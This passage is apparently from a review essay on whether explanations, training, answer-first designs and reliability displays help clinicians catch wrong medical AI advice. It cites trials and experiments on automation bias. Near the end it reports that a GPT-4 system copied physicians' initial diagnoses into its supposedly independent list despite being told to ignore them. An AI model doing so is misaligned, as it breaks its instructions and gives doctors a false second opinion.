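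Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed, the next step would be to "walk into the room, do a leg raise, do a ultrasound" (raising the legs helps show whether a patient would benefit from more fluid). Disagreement might prompt such a check, but a chart of measurements already in the record does not make the check quicker. Some clinicians found the explanation extra work, and one described spending more mental energy trying to guess where the recommendation had come from.

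### Time and the threat of a lawsuit

Clinicians have more reason to skip a two-minute check when other patients are waiting. Time pressure should therefore make reassuring explanations more dangerous and quick checks more valuable. In the CORONET study, clinicians took more than twice as long to go against explained advice as to follow it, which would give a busy doctor a reason to agree.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied effort and pay, but not the time available. The pathology experiment had a ten-second limit but no comparison without explanations. Time pressure could even make doctors more likely to use an explanation to check the advice if it saves more time than it takes to read, as a mark on a small bleed might.

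Doctors may also worry about how a disagreement with the AI would look in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research in which mock jurors considered two cases where a radiologist missed something an AI had flagged. Jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time when the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, though Bettelheim does not say by how much.

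Both cases involved doctors who had overruled correct advice. A doctor who overrules wrong advice usually does the patient no harm, but she can't be sure at the time that the advice is wrong. She may find it safer to follow the alarm or order another scan, even when the reasons on the screen are weak. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries about such unnecessary scans and examinations.

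Liability could also encourage checking. Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, which in effect makes L larger. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they knew the AI's error rate. The research didn't test whether an explanation would change the jurors' view.

### Can an explanation help with one patient?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explanations can support decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their reasoning, explanations can help examine how a model behaves in general, but a user often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and relies on intuition instead. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous testing of models, on the developers' own data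 and elsewhere, instead of requiring explanations.

In reply, Cinà and colleagues argue that this problem mainly affects images and that users can learn to avoid the pitfalls. During the research, Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, which develops medical AI. The evidence supports parts of each position.

**Users may be unable to judge the explanation of a single case.** This is often true when the explanation is an image. The neurosurgeons couldn't tell what the colour maps meant, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes such explanations as unstable and of limited fidelity to the model. But participants in *Fool Me Once?* seem to have treated visible faults in explanations as a warning.

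**Clinicians can check structured patient data, but checking the advice takes more than that.** A doctor can confirm that a glucose level is correct and consider whether it fits the patient, but she can't confirm from the chart that the model gave it the right weight or that it justifies the diagnosis. The clinician who rejected the sepsis advice knew what blood urea nitrogen was and still couldn't follow the recommendation. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the explanation for a cause. In the antidepressant experiment, the list of features, which no real model had produced, showed no sign of helping prescribers avoid bad advice.

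**Users can be trained.** Cinà and colleagues point out that we don't abandon significance tests just because researchers often misuse p-values, and that hospitals already let only specialists operate radiography machines. These are good arguments for trying training, but they don't show that it would help clinicians judge advice that comes with an explanation. Most of the clinicians who missed the biased heat maps didn't know that such bias was possible, so their results don't show what trained users could do.

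**Testing the model is a more direct safeguard.** Cinà and colleagues agree that testing is essential but see no need to choose between it and explanations. They note that clinical trials often involve unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date, and suggest that doctors who notice odd explanations could alert others to a wider fault. Testing is a better way than explanations to establish how often a model is wrong, so it gives doctors a more reliable value for p. But a doctor who knows that the model is wrong about one patient in 20 still doesn't know whether it is wrong about the current patient.

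Ghassemi has since co-authored *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that qualified experts test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations added afterwards. The paper calls this verification, meaning certification of how well a system performs, whereas Fok and Weld use the word to mean checking a single answer. A hospital could certify a sepsis model this way, and the doctor at the bedside might still have no quick way to tell whether a particular alert is false.

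## What else could make clinicians better judges of AI advice?

A doctor who can't quickly check a particular alert might still learn from experience which patients the software gets wrong. Hospitals could also train doctors to expect errors, and designers could change what the screen shows and when. Researchers have tested some of these measures on clinicians, but for others the best evidence comes from studies of lay people.

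### Learning from patients' outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. In two online experiments, a total of 223 people who said they were physicians each saw 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an unproven drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The AI did not explain its classifications, so the experiments cannot show whether explanations help or hinder learning.

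The AI's classifications had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

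| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians rated the drug about 20 points more effective for the patients the AI had classified as highly sensitive. Lay people had made the same mistake in an earlier version of the task. In the first experiment, physicians' views of the AI's reliability did not predict how closely their treatment choices followed its classifications.

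Vinas and colleagues reasonably conclude that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence, but following the AI also left them with less evidence to learn from. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so she saw only about three of them go without the drug. She also treated about 17 of the other patients. With groups this small, the recovery rates of the two treated groups would differ by 15 percentage points or more about three times in ten by chance. A physician who started with some faith in the AI would not have had strong reason to lose it.

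The AI may also have had little effect on the high ratings for a useless drug. For "highly sensitive" patients, the average rating in both experiments was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that figure without allowing for patients who would have recovered anyway.

The researchers acknowledge that physicians could not use their medical knowledge because the disease was fictitious, and that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. On a ward, doctors know more about the patient but get worse feedback, since they may never learn whether an alert was right.

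A single session also can't show what happens over months of use. The Norwegian clinicians assessing infants used AI advice with explanations in a real clinic, but for only nine patients, whose diagnoses were still unknown. Long use could even make clinicians worse judges if it weakens specialist skills that help them catch wrong advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which endoscopists who had used AI routinely became worse at detection without it, but that study did not measure how they responded to wrong advice. None of this evidence shows whether clinicians get better at using explanations over weeks or months.

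### Training physicians to expect errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

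After adjustment, physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages cover all six cases, including three without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, and all six cases were about equally hard, physicians still made the right diagnosis about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong.

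Part of the gap may come from not receiving good advice, since the comparison group had correct recommendations for all six cases. No group worked without AI, so we don't know how many of these cases the physicians would have got wrong unaided.

The trial also can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, writes that the training "made no difference" to automation bias, but untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make wrong advice harmless.

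Ashoo also describes a 2026 study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher. Training could improve that rate considerably, but testing whether it does would require a comparison group of clinicians without the training.

A brief introduction to explanation methods may not be enough to make clinicians better judges of AI advice. Bjelogrlic and colleagues briefed a panel at Geneva University Hospitals, which included clinicians, patients and software developers, for up to 20 minutes on how these methods work and where they fail. The briefing did not substantially change how much transparency the panel wanted, but the researchers did not test whether it helped anyone spot errors. The panel's top priority was human review of automated decisions, which protects patients only if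 the reviewer notices the mistakes.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also add measures that make clinicians stop and think. These are called cognitive forcing and came from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

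In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think for themselves before accepting AI advice, such as having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or making them wait for the advice. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. The participants were online workers, not clinicians.

Clinicians can notice disagreement more easily if they record their own answer before seeing the AI's. A doctor who has already written "heart failure" has a reason to look again when the AI reports pneumonia. This can't help when she and the AI make the same mistake, as happened in most of the neurosurgeons' decisions that agreed with a wrong prediction. She may also cling to her answer when the AI is right. Answering first lowered people's accuracy in the image-labelling experiment mentioned earlier.

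*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the best clinical comparison of the two orders. Seventy US physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first. Others gave their own answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the system could compare the physician's reasoning with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

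| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Physicians scored 75% before they saw any AI advice. The overall difference in scores between physicians who saw the advice first and those who saw it second could be due to chance, as could the difference in time. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient's care, the group that saw the advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

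This doesn't mean the AI should always go first. The AI averaged 87% on its own, so an order that gave it more influence would tend to raise scores. The researchers did not plant errors in its advice or report separately how physicians handled its mistakes. In the skin experiment, physicians who saw a written rationale first seemed more deferential, but the difference was only three or four people.

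Everett and colleagues also found an unexpected problem with having the physician answer first. The AI sometimes copied the physician's ideas, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. This copying makes the AI less useful as a second opinion. A hospital could avoid it by recording the physician's answer without showing it to the AI.

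Forcing people to think doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three measures meant to make them think failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among those who least enjoyed effortful thinking. The paper does not specify whether the participants were clinicians.

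Discussing a decision with the AI may work better than simply requiring an answer. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave their opinions on separate aspects of a decision, then discussed with the AI the points where they disagreed. These participants relied on its advice more appropriately than people given conventional explanations. This would take too long for many alerts, but might suit a difficult diagnosis that can wait.

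### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In 2023, Miller proposed a more radical change, called evaluative AI. The system would present evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. For the woman with fever and fast breathing, it might list her raised lactate as evidence of sepsis and the possible seizure as another explanation for the lactate. The doctor would have no recommendation to simply accept, and would see evidence that a rationale written to support "sepsis" might leave out.

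A doctor who sees the evidence without the AI's verdict loses a recommendation that is usually right. Withholding the verdict would help only if the evidence improved doctors' judgement enough to make up for the correct answers they no longer saw. Doctors would also have more to read.

Research on fact-checking suggests that people will use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, they could open two of the documents the AI had used. They could then accept its verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

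Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. If clinicians did the same, those who trust the AI most might be the least likely to read the evidence, even though they need it most.

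The experiment did not directly test Miller's proposal, because the AI still gave a verdict. People may also find evidence useful without making better decisions. When the researchers first tried the task on a few people with no time limit, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Doctors in a busy emergency department may have less time.

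A link to the evidence may not be enough to make people check it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people clicked on the sources behind an AI's answers only 22–28% of the time. Ashoo points out that a doctor who opens every source also has to decide whether the AI interpreted each study correctly and whether its conclusion follows from all of them together. All this checking may amount to most of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

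Everett and colleagues' system was fairly close to Miller's idea, since it showed evidence for and against each diagnosis. But it also ranked the diagnoses, and no group used the AI without seeing the evidence, so the trial can't show whether the evidence helped.

### Cues for particular steps in a decision

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, suggest treating a medical AI's display as a set of cues that may each influence a different part of a decision. A cue can be a recommendation, an unusual feature of the case, or what other doctors did for similar patients. One of their prototypes let doctors select a treatment plan for sepsis and see the predicted risk that the patient would need a second drug, so they could compare plans without the software choosing one for them.

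The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases with these tools. Some cues helped the physicians consider alternatives, for example, while others helped them resolve contradictions. The researchers recommend focusing on decisions that leave doctors a lot of discretion, and giving doctors information they don't already have.

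This approach fits an earlier study by the same lead author, in which intensive care clinicians often adopted part of a recommendation and changed the rest. It also avoids taking up doctors' time with advice about straightforward cases. But the researchers set out to learn how cues influence reasoning and when clinicians value them, not whether cues lead clinicians to reject more wrong advice. A cue can also mislead. If most doctors gave similar patients too much fluid, showing their choices could spread the mistake.

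### How reliable is the AI for this patient?

Another option is to tell doctors how often the AI is right. An overall figure has limited value, because it is the same for every patient. Suppose the sepsis software is right about 80% of 200 patients, but its accuracy varies between two groups:

| | Patients | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patients | 150 | 135 (90%) | 15 |
| Patients with a recent seizure | 50 | 25 (50%) | 25 |
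| All patients | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 |

A doctor who knows only the overall figure has no reason to check one patient more carefully than another. If she knows the figure for each group, she can concentrate on the 50 patients with a recent seizure, who account for 25 of the 40 errors. But the other 15 errors are in a group with a reassuring figure of 90%, which may make her less likely to catch them.

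*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing physicians the AI's record on similar cases. It reports that this improved decisions in an experiment with 272 participants, while stating the AI's overall accuracy did not. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, as it has the same number of participants and several of the same researchers. In that experiment, lay people judged whether someone earned more or less than $80,000 a year.

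The AI was right in 32 of 40 cases. Participants were right 78.0% of the time without its help, 79.0% when they saw only its predictions, and 79.6% when they were also told its overall accuracy. They were right 81.5% of the time when they saw its record on similar people, which was no better than the 82.5% with an ordinary confidence score. The record's 2.5-point lead over predictions alone could also be due to chance.

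The researchers deliberately made these displays misleading for four of the AI's eight errors. For the other four, the confidence score and the record were both below 80%, which gave participants some warning. The table shows how each display changed the odds that participants followed the advice, compared with showing the prediction alone.

| | Confidence score | Record on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
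| Right advice | 2.1 times the odds | 2.2 times |
| Wrong advice with a low figure | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Wrong advice with a high figure | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

The confidence score and the record on similar cases both helped people reject wrong advice when the figure was low. When the figure was high, people who saw either display were more likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw only the prediction. Gurney and colleagues nevertheless describe the record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. That is true at best in comparison with the confidence score, and Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

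Even so, both displays increased the use of correct advice without clearly increasing the use of wrong advice overall. That looks more like better judgement than greater trust. In practice, the benefit would depend on what share of the AI's errors came with a warning, which the researchers had fixed at half.

Hospitals could instead tell clinicians which kinds of case an AI tends to get wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this approach outside medicine. In one task, people became more accurate mainly because they followed the AI more often in cases the descriptions did not cover. A warning about some cases may therefore make people trust the AI more in the others. In another task, which used satellite images, people given the descriptions were no more accurate overall than the AI alone.

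### A warning light for physicians

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their randomised trial included 72 physicians who had already had AI training. Each assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

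Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging because it comes from physicians and from a test that included plenty of wrong advice. However, it combines cases with right and wrong advice. When half the recommendations are wrong, physicians could improve their average just by becoming more suspicious of all of them.

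The trial also can't show which part of the display helped. Given the results for lay people, the rating for each case seems more likely to have mattered than the overall accuracy figure. But the rating is itself advice from AI, so a doctor who follows the traffic light may be relying on three more models. If they share ChatGPT's mistake, the light may wrongly reassure her. Errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to catch than mistakes that several models make on their own.

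### When the parts of the advice disagree

Some systems combine several kinds of data, such as an X-ray and blood results. Showing a separate verdict for each kind might help a doctor notice when the overall advice is poorly supported. Mishra and colleagues tested separate verdicts and written explanations, alone and together, in their used-car experiment with lay people. The table shows the effect of adding each one, averaged over the groups with and without the other.

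| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations led people to follow more of the right advice. People also rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. The separate verdicts also led people to follow more of the right advice, but clearly made them less likely to reject wrong advice.

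People became more willing to follow the AI when they saw that the photographs and the specifications pointed to the same verdict. Seeing that the two disagreed did not change their decisions.

In this experiment, agreement between the AI's parts didn't make its advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its parts agreed. In a hospital, an X-ray and a blood test that point to the same diagnosis may well be better evidence than either alone, so doctors would often be right to find agreement reassuring. Doctors might also know better than car buyers how to interpret disagreement, but the experiment can't show whether either is true.

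Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and telling users what it means for the system's reliability. For the feverish woman, the screen might show that the blood results suggest sepsis but the X-ray does not, and that the software has been right about only half of such patients. The doctor would then have a reason to doubt the alert and know where to start checking. The researchers have not yet tested whether this helps people catch more errors.
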